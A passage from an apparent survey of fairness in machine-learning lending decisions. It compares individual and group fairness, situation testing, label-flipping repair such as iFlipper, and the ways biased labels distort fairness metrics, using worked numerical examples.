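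On the same condition, individual fairness rules out several other practices in what Dwork and colleagues call a "catalog of evils". One is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are mostly poor or people of colour. Another is reverse tokenism, in which, for example, a bank that rejects members of a minority also rejects one obviously better-qualified person from the majority, so that it can point to that person if accused of discrimination.

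The condition protects only people whom the measure rates as similar. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which a minority makes up 10%. Nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, and so do an equal number of people from the majority. A lender that wants to avoid the minority could show a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score. The lender would treat similar people alike, yet drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. Comparing group rates would reveal this difference.

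### Situation testing

Courts and regulators use situation testing to detect discrimination. Investigators compare pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, and check whether they get the same decision. *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) adapts this method to past decisions in a dataset. The program searches the records for people who already resemble one another, so no one has to send out matched applicants.

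When a bank has refused a woman a loan, the program first measures her distance from every other applicant, leaving sex out of the calculation. For a number such as income, the distance between two people is the difference between their values divided by the range in the data. For a category such as type of job, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The overall distance is the average across attributes. If incomes run from $20,000 to $120,000, two people who earn $30,000 and $35,000 are 0.05 apart on income. If type of job is the only other attribute compared, and theirs is the same, they are 0.025 apart overall.

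The program then finds the k women and the k men nearest to her and compares the two rejection rates:

Δ = (share of the k women rejected) − (share of the k men rejected)

If Δ is larger than some tolerance, usually zero, and the difference is statistically significant, the program marks her as a possible victim of discrimination. Luong and colleagues train a model on these marks to describe which kinds of applicant the bank discriminates against. They also change the decisions for the marked people before anyone trains a lending model on the data.

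Comparing several people on each side guards against reading too much into one odd decision. Alvarez and Ruggieri calculate a lower limit for the true difference. At the usual 5% significance level it is

Δ − 1.645 × √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates. Suppose that the bank rejected seven of the ten nearest women and three of the ten nearest men. Then Δ is 0.4 and the lower limit is about 0.06, so the difference is significant. With five neighbours on each side and rates of 60% and 20%, Δ is again 0.4, but the lower limit falls to about −0.07 and the gap could be chance. (The formula is an approximation, and exact methods are safer for samples this small.) Even a significant result only establishes that there is a case to answer.

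Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, used a simpler form of situation testing to clean training data. They changed the protected attribute in each row and removed the row if a model's prediction changed. This removed between 3% of rows (income data, by race) and 19% (a bank's marketing data, by age). Nobody knows how many of those rows had wrong labels, because the datasets contain no true labels to compare them with.

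### Case 2

Comparing the groups in case 2 would reveal nothing even if the auditor knew every true label, because in each group the reviewers rejected 10 of the 50 creditworthy people and everyone who was not creditworthy.

| Measure of the labels | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled positive | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| Positive labels that are correct | 100% | 100% |
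| Negative labels that are correct | 83% | 83% |

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration all hold. Situation testing doesn't help either, because it still compares rates between groups, only among people similar to one individual. Among the applicants similar to any wronged member of Q, about a fifth of those from Q and about a fifth of those from P have a negative label, so the difference, Δ, is close to zero.

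The errors become visible when the auditor compares each applicant with all similar applicants, regardless of group. Suppose the 100 creditworthy applicants fall into 20 sets of five, and each set contains members of both groups with nearly identical files. The other 100 applicants resemble only one another. For the consistency score, each creditworthy applicant's neighbours are the other four members of the set.

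For a wronged applicant, an average of about 81% of these neighbours have a positive label, so the gap is 0.81. For a creditworthy applicant with the correct label, an average of about 20% of the neighbours have a negative one, so the gap is 0.20. The other 100 applicants have no gap. The average over all 200 is

(20 × 0.81 + 80 × 0.20) / 200 ≈ 0.16

and the consistency score is 0.84. With correct labels it would be 1. The auditor can also see where the trouble is. In a set with four positive labels and one negative, the negative one stands out, and a second reviewer could start with that file.

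### Flipping the fewest labels

Zhang, Tae and colleagues (2023), in *iFlipper*, built a program that makes such corrections automatically, before anyone trains a model. It treats the dataset as a graph in which each person is a point and a link joins any two people who count as similar. Each link has a weight Wᵢⱼ that reflects how similar persons i and j are. A violation is a link between two people with different labels, and it counts for as much as the link's weight. The program looks for the smallest number of label changes that brings the total of the violations down to a limit m. If ỹᵢ is a person's observed label and zᵢ the new one, the problem is to

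minimise Σᵢ | zᵢ − ỹᵢ |

subject to Σ Wᵢⱼ | zᵢ − zⱼ | ≤ m, with every zᵢ equal to 0 or 1

where the second sum runs over all linked pairs. A limit of zero would require every linked pair to agree. Zhang and colleagues let the user choose a higher limit, because forcing full agreement can make the trained model less accurate.

The problem is hard because whether one flip helps can depend on other flips. In a row of four applicants, each linked to the next, with labels positive, positive, negative and negative, the only violation is between the middle two. Flipping either of their labels moves the violation by one link, so a program that makes one flip at a time, and only when it helps, gets stuck. Flipping the first two labels together would remove the violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

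They therefore relax the problem by allowing labels between 0 and 1. This makes it a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently, but the solution may include labels of 0.5. Suppose that two applicants with positive labels are each linked to the same two applicants with negative labels, which makes four violations, and that the limit is two. Changing both positive labels to 0.5 meets the limit, because each link then counts as half a violation. Rounding both labels up to 1 would bring back all four violations.

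To solve this, Zhang and colleagues first prove that one can always rework the best relaxed answer so that all the fractional labels have the same value. The total of the violations then changes linearly with that value, so at least one of 0 and 1 leaves the total no higher than before. The program moves the value to an end that meets this condition. In the example it chooses 0, which removes every violation but flips two labels. One flip would have been enough, so the program finishes by restoring original labels for as long as the total stays within the limit.

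iFlipper outperformed earlier methods on census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Zhang and colleagues tuned each method to a consistency score of about 0.94. A logistic regression model trained on iFlipper's labels classified 84.4% of test cases correctly, compared with 79.7% to 82.6% for three methods that change how the data describe people, including the one by Zemel and colleagues. In another experiment, training on iFlipper's labels instead of the original ones raised consistency from 0.917 to 0.955 and lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 85.3%. iFlipper's advantage was less clear on a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants.

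Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against uncorrected test labels. Their experiments show that a model can become more consistent and still agree with those labels almost as often as before, but they do not show that the flipped labels had been wrong.

In case 2, though, the true labels are known, so one can calculate how well this kind of repair would work. With a limit of zero and every link inside a set of five counted equally, the repair that changes the fewest labels gives everyone in a set the label most of them already have. On average, this corrects about 17 of the 20 wrong labels. But the careless reviewer's mistakes fell at random, and in about one of the 20 sets they affected three or more of the five people. There, the repair keeps the wrong labels and changes the correct ones to match, which harms about two more people on average. The number of creditworthy applicants with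 a negative label still falls from 20 to about five.

### When most of the similar people are wronged

iFlipper rests on the premise, in Zhang and colleagues' words, that "any label that reduces individual fairness" is biased. A case with three applicants shows what is wrong with it. All three are creditworthy and have nearly identical files. The reviewers wrongly rejected two and rightly accepted the third. The labels could be made to agree by accepting the first two, which takes two flips, or by rejecting the third, which takes one. The program rejects the third.

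Zhang and colleagues use this same pattern to introduce their method. Their diagram shows three similar people, one with a positive label and two with negative ones, and the program flips the positive label. This is correct if the positive label was the mistake, but the graph doesn't show whether it was. In the loan example, the flip raises the consistency score from 0.33 to 1 but reduces the number of correct labels from one to none.

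Fleisher makes the same point on a larger scale with a college that rejects every applicant. The college satisfies the definition, but applicants who would have done well there can still rightly complain. Fleisher concludes that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. For labels, this means that a difference between the labels of similar people is evidence of a mistake somewhere, but deciding whose label to change takes further evidence.

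Two similar people can both be labelled correctly and still have different labels. People of the same age, education and occupation may earn $45,000 and $55,000. Their labels in the census data differ because their incomes do, and changing either label would make it wrong. Similarly, if five loan applicants have identical files and people with such files repay 80% of the time, on average one of the five will default, and that applicant's correct label will differ from the others. The premise that similar people should have the same label fits a reviewer's judgement better than an outcome, because reviewers should reach the same verdict on identical files even though the people described in them may not all repay.

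### Better comparisons and trusted labels

Defenders of individual fairness can blame a crude similarity measure, and researchers have proposed several better ones. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns from data how much weight to give each attribute. *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (2016) uses a causal model of the attributes to guide the search for similar people.

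Alvarez and Ruggieri go further by changing which people the program looks for. They imagine a woman who earns $35,000, has $7,048 in her account and is refused a loan. Ordinary situation testing would compare her with men who have about the same salary and savings. But if women in that society earn less because they are women, a man with her salary is not in an equivalent position. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore use a causal model to estimate what she would have had as a man, which is a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. They then compare women near her actual figures with men near the estimated ones. In their experiments, this method found more possible cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing did. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the causal model, which they describe as one agreed view of the problem and not necessarily the correct one.

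A better measure of similarity can find wronged people whom a crude one misses, but it cannot help the third applicant, because it describes the files and the mistake is in the labels. If it places the three applicants close together, the smallest repair is the same as before. If it moves the third away from the other two, the violations disappear but the two wrong labels remain.

Another answer is to let the repair change labels in only one direction. Ben-David and colleagues argue that a definition of individual fairness should account for the fact that some decisions are better for a person than others. A program that could only change rejections to acceptances would help the two wronged applicants and leave the third alone. Sengamedu and Pham (2023) tried something similar in *FAIRLABEL*. They train a model on the majority group alone, apply it to the minority, and change a negative label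 to positive wherever the model predicts a positive one. To test the method, they planted errors against the minority in artificial data. The method reversed 86.7% of these errors, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on everyone, but it also gave slightly more people a positive label they should not have had.

This method works when one knows whom the errors hurt. In case 2, it would probably correct the errors for most of the ten wronged members of whichever group the lender called the minority. It would do nothing for the ten in the other group, creating a gap between the groups where there was none before.

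The most promising answer is to obtain trustworthy labels for at least some people and prevent the program from changing them. If the third applicant's acceptance is fixed and the limit is zero, the program can make the three labels agree only by accepting the other two. A lender already has some trustworthy labels, because it knows which of its borrowers repaid. But giving similar applicants the label of a borrower who repaid assumes that they would have repaid too. If most of them were bad risks and the borrower was the exception, the program would change several correct rejections into mistaken acceptances.

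Trusted labels are also scarce for the people who need them most. Sengamedu and Pham consider asking experts to judge old cases again, but note that the information behind the original decisions may be gone and that the experts may share the original bias. In case 1, the lender turned away everyone in the district, so it has no repaid loan there to hold fixed.

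## The view that the two do not conflict

An auditor can find case 1 by comparing groups and case 2 by comparing individuals, so there is good reason to use both tests. But the two can seem to require opposite corrections. Suppose an employer's model favours men when it chooses whom to interview, and the employer adjusts it to bring the interview rates of men and women closer together. A man who loses his interview as a result then complains that the employer invited women with very similar qualifications.

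Many technical papers treat this as a conflict between group and individual fairness and look for the best compromise. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) uses the example to argue that the two do not conflict in principle. The man and the employer disagree about why men's and women's applications differ and whether applicants should be held responsible for the difference. Each could express their position as either a group or an individual definition of fairness.

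### Why people differ and what they answer for

Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike has no content until someone decides which similarities count. A man and a woman with the same record are alike only if one leaves sex out of the comparison, and the maxim gives no reason to leave it out.

Binns bases this view on egalitarianism, the usual justification for group fairness. According to one version, luck egalitarianism, it is fair for people to end up worse off through their own choices but not through circumstances they couldn't control. A similarity measure can include this idea. If two applicants have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, a college may judge the second-language applicant better qualified and set the distances between applicants accordingly. The college then corrects for a disadvantage that a whole group shares while still comparing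 individuals.

A model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features, so even an individually fair model generalises, though over much smaller groups. Someone might reply that it still matters whether an institution judges people as individuals or as members of a group, but an institution that judges people by a model's predictions never judges them purely as individuals. Binns concludes that anyone who objects to all such generalising should reconsider using a model at all.

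Suppose, for example, that a college's applicants from group A score 100 points lower on the SAT, on average, than its applicants from group B. If the college believes greater adversity explains the gap, it can count an applicant from A with 1500 points as similar to one from B with 1600, or it can simply require demographic parity. If it believes personal choices explain the gap, it can compare raw scores or require calibration.

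| Assumed reason for the gap | Individual definition | Group definition |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity on raw scores | Calibration |
| Unjust circumstances | Similarity on scores adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

On this view, the conflicts are between the rows of the table. Raw similarity conflicts with demographic parity, as in the employer's case. Adjusted similarity conflicts with calibration, and in that conflict the individual definition favours the disadvantaged group. Two group definitions can also conflict. Binns cites COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It could not have both equal false positive rates and equal calibration across racial groups.

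In another of the examples, a bank's records show that women repaid less often than men, partly because clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines and partly because more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. Binns treats both as unjust circumstances, but only the leniency is label bias, because a man and a woman who paid equally late could get different labels. The women with unpredictable expenses really did miss payments, and the bank has to decide whether to hold that against them. If it decides not to, it should expect more missed payments, whereas correcting the clerks' errors need not increase them.

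### Two assumptions about the data

Binns connects the argument to a 2016 framework by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. They distinguish the qualities that a decision-maker cares about, the observable features and labels, and the decisions. A college may care about self-control but have only an applicant's answers to a survey about it, so it has to assume something about how well the answers reflect self-control.

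Friedler and co-authors describe two such assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the data show people as they are. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are alike in the underlying quality, so any gap between them comes from the measurement.

In case 1, 50% of group P and 30% of group Q have positive labels. A lender who trusts the data concludes that members of Q are less likely to repay, and sees nothing wrong with lending to fewer of them. A lender who assumes the groups are alike concludes that the labels are wrong and that using them to decide who gets a loan would be unjust.

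The labels cannot show which lender is right. The observed base rate depends on both the true base rate and the error rates, and many combinations give 30%. If reviewers never approve a bad risk, these are some of them:

| True base rate in Q | Share of creditworthy members rejected | Observed base rate in Q |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |

The last row describes case 1. But the lender would have the same labels in all three situations, and another thousand files from the same reviewers would only make the 30% figure more precise.

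Assuming that the groups are alike means that P and Q have the same true base rate, but it does not establish what that rate is. Reviewers wrongly rejected 20 members of Q if the rate is 50%, or wrongly approved 20 members of P if it is 30%. The assumption also does not identify which applicants were mislabeled. If the rate is 50%, for example, 50 of the 70 negative labels in Q are correct, and the other 20 could belong to any of those 70 applicants.

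Binns accepts that these assumptions are open to dispute and that people may reasonably challenge a company's right to choose between them. A decision-maker that has to go so far beyond the data may conclude that it should not use a model.

Neither assumption helps in cases 2 and 3, where both groups have an observed base rate of 40%. The lender who trusts the data sees no problem, and the lender who assumes that the groups are alike sees the equal rates it expected, so both overlook 20 wronged applicants. Binns holds that both families contain definitions to suit any assumption, but the examples all concern gaps between groups. A lender who assumes that one reviewer was careless can test this by comparing similar files, but not by comparing P with Q.

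### When similar treatment brings equal rates

If two groups are alike, treating similar people similarly should give the groups similar acceptance rates. Dwork and colleagues proved a precise version of this. It uses the Earthmover distance, which measures how far apart two groups are. Imagine each group as a pile of earth spread over all the possible files, with more earth where more of its members are. The distance is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other:

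d_EM(P, Q) = min Σ h(x, y) × d(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the share of the earth that moves from file x to file y, d(x, y) is how far apart the similarity measure places those files, and the minimum is over all ways of turning one pile into the other. For every model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition, with total variation as the distance between outcomes,

gap between acceptance rates ≤ d_EM(P, Q)

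If no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair model has a gap as large as the limit.

Suppose the similarity measure puts two applicants at distance 0 if both are creditworthy or neither is, and at distance 1 otherwise. In case 1, half of each group is creditworthy, so the two groups have the same distribution and the Earthmover distance between them is 0. Every individually fair model must then accept equal shares of P and Q. If the measure used the observed labels instead, 50% of P but 30% of Q would count as creditworthy. Matching the two distributions would require moving 20% of the mass a distance of 1, so the Earthmover distance would be 0.2. A model that accepts 50% of P and 30% of Q could then count as individually fair.

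When the measure places the groups far apart, an institution that wants equal rates has to give something up. Dwork and colleagues consider a minority whose members all have low credit scores, and a measure that places low scorers close to one another and far from high scorers. If the minority sees the better loan offer as often as the majority does, low scorers in the majority must see it about as often too, because they are close to the minority. The lender then has little choice but to treat everyone the same, whatever their score.

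Their alternative requires equal rates, and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. It matches members of the minority with members of the majority so that the total distance is as small as possible, and gives people in the minority the average treatment of their matches. This is better than imposing equal rates alone, because it still makes some use of the distances between the groups, which makes it harder to deliberately pick the wrong members of the minority.

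Dwork and colleagues also consider changing the similarity measure. One argument for affirmative action is that credit scores or test results don't reflect potential that people lacked the resources to develop. If so, the strongest members of the minority should count as similar to the strongest members of the majority, whatever their raw scores. Binns pairs this adjusted similarity with demographic parity.

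### When equal rates require different treatment

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove a result that seems to contradict Binns. They adjust a model's numerical predictions as little as possible to give every group the same distribution of predictions. Requiring the smallest change rules out trivial solutions such as giving everyone the same prediction.

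They then ask whether the adjustment can satisfy a Lipschitz condition. Write y for a person's original prediction, z for the person's group and f(y, z) for the adjusted prediction. For some constant K, every two people must satisfy

| f(y₁, z₁) − f(y₂, z₂) | ≤ K × | y₁ − y₂ |

Under mild assumptions, no value of K works unless the original predictions already had the same spread in every group.

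Xu and Strohmer illustrate the adjustment with a college that predicts students' grades. At each percentile, the college replaces the men's prediction and the women's prediction with the average of the two. Suppose the predictions for women are 0.4 grade points higher at every percentile. The adjustment then lowers every woman's prediction by 0.2 and raises every man's by 0.2. If a man and a woman both had an original prediction of 3.2, his becomes 3.4 and hers becomes 3.0. The condition allows no difference between their adjusted predictions, however large K is, because K multiplies the difference between their original predictions, which is zero.

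A looser condition requires only that people whose original predictions differ by less than ε have adjusted predictions that differ by less than δ. Xu and Strohmer show that the adjustment meets this condition if no prediction moves by more than (δ − ε)/2. In the example each prediction moves by 0.2, so with ε at 0.1 the college would have to set δ at 0.5. If it made only half the adjustment, each prediction would move by 0.1 and δ could be 0.3, but half of the gap between men and women would remain.

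The proof depends on measuring similarity by the original predictions. Someone who thinks the predictions understate men's ability by 0.4 would deny that the man and woman at 3.2 were alike. Xu and Strohmer distinguish a person's position in the whole population from their position within a group. By the group standard, the median man and the median woman are alike, and the adjustment gives them the same prediction.

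Their theorem is therefore compatible with Binns's argument. It proves that raw similarity and demographic parity conflict whenever the predictions differ by group, but not that raw similarity is the right standard. Adjusting the predictions to reach demographic parity makes them less accurate if they were accurate to begin with, but may correct them if they were skewed by group.

### Tracking the base rates

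Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, connects the two families through their form. Base rate tracking is a group criterion that requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. It combines two requirements, that the gap in scores be no larger than the gap in base rates and that it be no smaller. The requirement that it be no larger is

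| average score of P − average score of Q | ≤ | base rate of P − base rate of Q |

Eva's base rate tracking condition has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, with groups in place of people and the gap in base rates in place of the similarity measure. The two conditions are only analogous, so a model can satisfy one and violate the other. Eva prefers the group version because anyone can calculate base rates, whereas there is no principled way to measure how similar two people are.

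Eva acknowledges an obvious weakness in the group version. If a lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a badly qualified member of the same group, the group averages stay the same. Eva responds by adding other group criteria, such as equal error rates or calibration. But these criteria require labels, and base rate tracking is incompatible with equalized odds in all but trivial settings.

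Base rate tracking also depends on having the right base rates. In case 1, we can compare a model that copies the observed labels with one that gets everyone's true label right.

| Model | Gap in average scores | Test with observed base rates (gap of 20 points) | Test with true base rates (no gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the observed labels | 20 points | Passes | Fails, gap too large |
| Predicts the true labels | 0 | Fails, gap too small | Passes |

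With the observed base rates, the requirement that resembles individual fairness permits a gap of up to 20 points, so it allows the reviewers' error. The other requirement, that the gap be no smaller than that, means a model must repeat the error to pass, so the correct model fails.

Eva holds that statistical criteria of this kind judge an algorithm and not the process that produced its data. An institution could accept unequal scores as fair and still favour the disadvantaged group when it makes decisions. That would help the people in the district only if the institution had another way to learn that the scores were too low.

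### Measuring inequality between and within groups

Most definitions of fairness give a yes or no answer. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, wanted to know how unfair a model is, and how much of the unfairness lies between groups. They borrowed a family of indices that economists use to measure inequality of income. Instead of an income, each person has a benefit:

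bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and yᵢ the label. The benefit is 1 for a correct decision, 0 for a deserving person whom the model rejects and 2 for an undeserving person whom it accepts. The index includes an exponent that the user chooses. With an exponent of 2 it is

I = (1/2n) Σᵢ [ (bᵢ/μ)² − 1 ]

where n is the number of people and μ is the average benefit. It equals zero when everyone has the same benefit.

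Take a model that copies the observed labels in the loan example, and compare its predictions with the true labels. The 20 wronged applicants have a benefit of 0, the other 180 have a benefit of 1, and the average is 0.9. The index is

[ 180 × ((1/0.9)² − 1) − 20 ] / 400 ≈ 0.056

The between-group part is the index recalculated with each person's benefit replaced by their group's average. In case 1 the averages are 1 in P and 0.8 in Q, so the between-group part is 0.006. The rest of the total is inequality within groups.

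| Case | Total | Between P and Q | Within P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |

The parts for case 1 don't quite add up to the total because of rounding. The total is the same in every case because the index depends only on how many people have each benefit, not on who they are. Even in case 1, where all the wronged applicants belong to Q, only a ninth of the inequality is between the groups. The rest is within Q, between the 20 wronged members and the 80 for whom the model was right.

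Separating the 40 applicants in the district from the rest of Q raises the part between groups from 0.006 to 0.025. Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing groups further never reduces this part. When every person is a separate group, it equals the total. Group and individual unfairness, measured this way, differ only in how finely one divides the population.

Closing a gap between groups can also raise the index's total. Suppose the lender in case 1 accepts 20 more members of Q, picked at random from the 70 with negative labels, so that both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%. On average, about six of the 20 are creditworthy and 14 are not. The part between groups falls to zero, but the total rises from 0.056 to about 0.071, because 14 wronged applicants still have no loan and 14 others now have one they cannot repay. If the lender knew enough to pick the 20 from the district, about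 ten would be creditworthy and the total would fall slightly, to 0.05.

Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of this. Minimising only the unfairness between groups leaves more total unfairness than the minimum possible, unless the model with the least total unfairness also has the least unfairness between groups. In their experiments, existing methods for equalising error rates removed the unfairness between groups but sometimes increased it within them, and some of the resulting models were less fair overall than models from ordinary training.

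All these calculations used the true labels. If the observed labels are used instead, a model that copies them is always right, so everyone has a benefit of 1 and the index is zero in all three cases. Speicher and colleagues assume that the labels record what people deserve, and their version of individual fairness requires similar outcomes for people who deserve similar outcomes. This removes the need for a similarity measure, but the index is then calculated without comparing the files, and that comparison revealed case 2.

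For demographic parity, Speicher and colleagues assign a benefit of 1 to anyone the model accepts and 0 to anyone it rejects, which requires no labels. The part between groups is then 0.031 in case 1 and zero in cases 2 and 3. The part within groups is of little use here because it is large whenever a lender accepts some people and rejects others, even if every decision is correct.

### Choosing a test in practice

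An institution that agrees with Binns still has to choose what to measure. One option is to use both families at once. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, reviewed methods that do this. The most common approach is to add two penalties to the quantity that a model minimises in training:

prediction loss + λ₁ × group unfairness + λ₂ × individual unfairness

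The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each kind of unfairness counts. A developer can try many combinations and compare the results, but Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on which to choose. If Binns is right, the choice depends on why the groups differ, so comparing results cannot settle it.

The evidence for these methods is also narrow. Most tests used the same few datasets, chiefly census incomes, COMPAS and German credit records. Most methods require data on every person's group during training, which lenders and employers often don't have. Only 56% of the methods had publicly available code.

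Benítez-Peña and colleagues regard the two families as mathematically incompatible except in trivial cases, though they also cite work suggesting that some trade-offs come from biased data. Case 1 is an example. With the true labels, a model could be accurate, accept half of each group and treat equally creditworthy people alike. With the observed labels, the prediction loss rewards the model for rejecting everyone in the district, while the group penalty pushes it to accept more of Q. A developer would see a trade-off between accuracy and fairness that exists only because the reviewers were wrong. In case 2 the observed base rates are equal, so the group penalty would not alert the developer in this way.

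The two definitions in each row of Binns's table also differ in how hard they are to apply. Binns acknowledges that demographic parity is easy to apply and that nobody has a clear process for choosing a similarity measure. An institution that suspects unjust circumstances is therefore likely to choose demographic parity, which cannot show whose labels are wrong.

Adjusting the similarity measure could in principle identify particular people, but only if the adjustment matches the errors. Adding the same number of points for every member of a disadvantaged group is correct only if the data understate them all equally. In case 1 the observed base rate is 50 points too low in the district and correct in the rest of Q, so it is 20 points too low for Q as a whole. Raising everyone in Q by 20 points would correct less than half of the error in the district and introduce a new error for the other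 60 applicants.

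## What group measures report when the labels are wrong

Suppose the lender in case 1 audits two models against the reviewers' labels. The copying model repeats those labels, and the accurate model accepts exactly the creditworthy people.

| | Copying model, P | Copying model, Q | Accurate model, P | Accurate model, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate, observed labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
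| False positive rate, observed labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| True positive rate, true labels | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, true labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the observed labels, the copying model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, although it refuses 20 of Q's 50 creditworthy applicants. The accurate model fails equalized odds because it accepts the 20 wronged people in the district, who are labeled as bad risks. Q has 70 people with negative labels, so the model's measured false positive rate there is 20 out of 70, or 29%.

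Calibration is misleading in the same way. Everyone the accurate model accepts in P has a positive label, but only 60% of those it accepts in Q do, so the model seems to overrate Q.

Only the acceptance rates rank the two models correctly, with a gap between the groups of 20 points for the copying model and none for the accurate one. Even that ranking relies on the two groups being equally creditworthy, which cannot be determined from the labels.

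### Missed positives that follow no feature

How far a measured error rate is from the true one depends on the kind of mistake the reviewers made. Suppose they had still wrongly rejected 20 creditworthy members of Q, but at random instead of by district. Let a be Q's true base rate, here 0.5, and b the share of its creditworthy members who keep their positive label, here 0.6. Let T and F be the model's true and false positive rates in Q, measured against actual creditworthiness.

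The people in Q with positive labels are a random sample of Q's creditworthy members. The model therefore accepts the same share of them as of all creditworthy members in Q, T, so the observed true positive rate is correct.

The negative labels cover a mixture of people. As shares of the whole group, 1 − a are bad risks and a(1 − b) are creditworthy people with the wrong label, which adds up to 1 − ab. The model accepts a share F of the bad risks and a share T of the wronged people. So

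observed false positive rate = [ (1 − a)F + a(1 − b)T ] / (1 − ab)

If T is 0.8 and F is 0.2, this comes to 0.26/0.7, or about 0.37. If the model works equally well in P, where the labels are correct, the audit gives false positive rates of 20% in P and 37% in Q, and the lender concludes that the model is too generous to Q. The obvious remedy, a stricter standard for Q, would hurt the group that the reviewers had already treated unfairly.

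An auditor who knew a and b could work backwards to F. But the observed base rate gives only their product, 30%, and several combinations fit the same audit:

| True base rate in Q | Share of creditworthy members who keep their label | Real false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 37% |
| 40% | 75% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |

In every row the auditor sees a base rate of 30%, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 37%.

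Random errors of this kind also distort calibration. Among people with a given score, the share with a positive label is b times the share who would repay. If 80% of the applicants in each group who score 0.8 would repay, the auditor finds positive labels for 80% of them in P and 48% in Q.

Errors in favour of a group have the opposite effect. Suppose Q's labels are correct, but the reviewers approved 40% of P's bad risks at random. P's negative labels are all correct, so its observed false positive rate is also correct. But some of its positive labels belong to bad risks, whom the model accepts less often than good risks. With the same T and F, the observed true positive rate in P falls from 80% to 63%. The model therefore appears to treat P unfairly, even though the reviewers favoured P.

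Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a general formula that covers errors in both directions:

observed true positive rate = Pr(Y = 1 | Ỹ = 1) × T + Pr(Y = 0 | Ỹ = 1) × F

The observed rate is therefore an average of the two real rates, weighted by the shares of positive labels that are right and wrong. If the reviewers' only error is labeling some good risks as bad, every positive label is right and the observed rate equals T.

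### Enforcing parity on wrong labels

A lender may also use the labels to train a model that has to satisfy a fairness constraint. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) examines whether a constraint satisfied on wrong labels is also satisfied on the true ones. The lender in the paper uses the wrong labels to score applicants, and accepts everyone above a threshold that can differ between groups. It chooses the thresholds that earn the most money while keeping some rate equal across groups, as measured on the wrong labels.

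| Error in the training labels | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Unqualified members of the advantaged group labelled qualified | Holds | Fails | Holds |

Equalized odds requires both error rates to be equal across groups, so either kind of label error can distort it. This matches the derivation above, in which missed positives leave the observed true positive rate unchanged and undeserved positives leave the false positive rate unchanged.

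Errors in the scores themselves have different effects. In artificial data, Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the average score of qualified people in the disadvantaged group. Equal false positive rates still held, but demographic parity and equal true positive rates failed.

A lender can satisfy a fairness constraint and still make bad decisions. When qualified people in the disadvantaged group are mislabelled as unqualified, an unconstrained lender raises only that group's threshold. A lender that must equalize true positive rates has to move both thresholds together, and Liao and Naghizadeh prove that both rise. Qualified people in both groups then lose loans they should have had. An auditor with every true label would still find equal true positive rates, because the rates have fallen equally.

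Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on American credit score data that give the chance of repayment at each score for black and white borrowers. Black borrowers made up 12% of the total, and 34% of them repaid, compared with 76% of white borrowers. They took these figures as the truth, then reduced black borrowers' repayment rates by the same proportion at every score. Demographic parity and equal true positive rates held no matter how large the reduction was. Under the constraint on false positive rates, the real gap grew from below 0.01 to about 0.04.

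The unconstrained lender refused all black applicants even at fairly low levels of label bias, an outcome that every fairness constraint prevented. This lender lost ten times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, so it required a repayment chance of at least 10/11, or about 91%. If a tenth of the positive labels are missing at every score, even an applicant who is certain to repay appears to have only a 90% chance, which is below that threshold.

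Liao and Naghizadeh also flipped labels in the census income data and the German credit records. They trained models under each constraint and measured the gap on the original labels. The table gives the slope of a line fitted to the results, so a larger number means the gap widened faster as they flipped more labels.

| Constraint | Incomes: qualified women flipped | Incomes: unqualified men flipped | Credit: qualified under-30s flipped | Credit: unqualified over-30s flipped |
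|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.187 | 0.003 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.575 | 0.131 | 0.166 |

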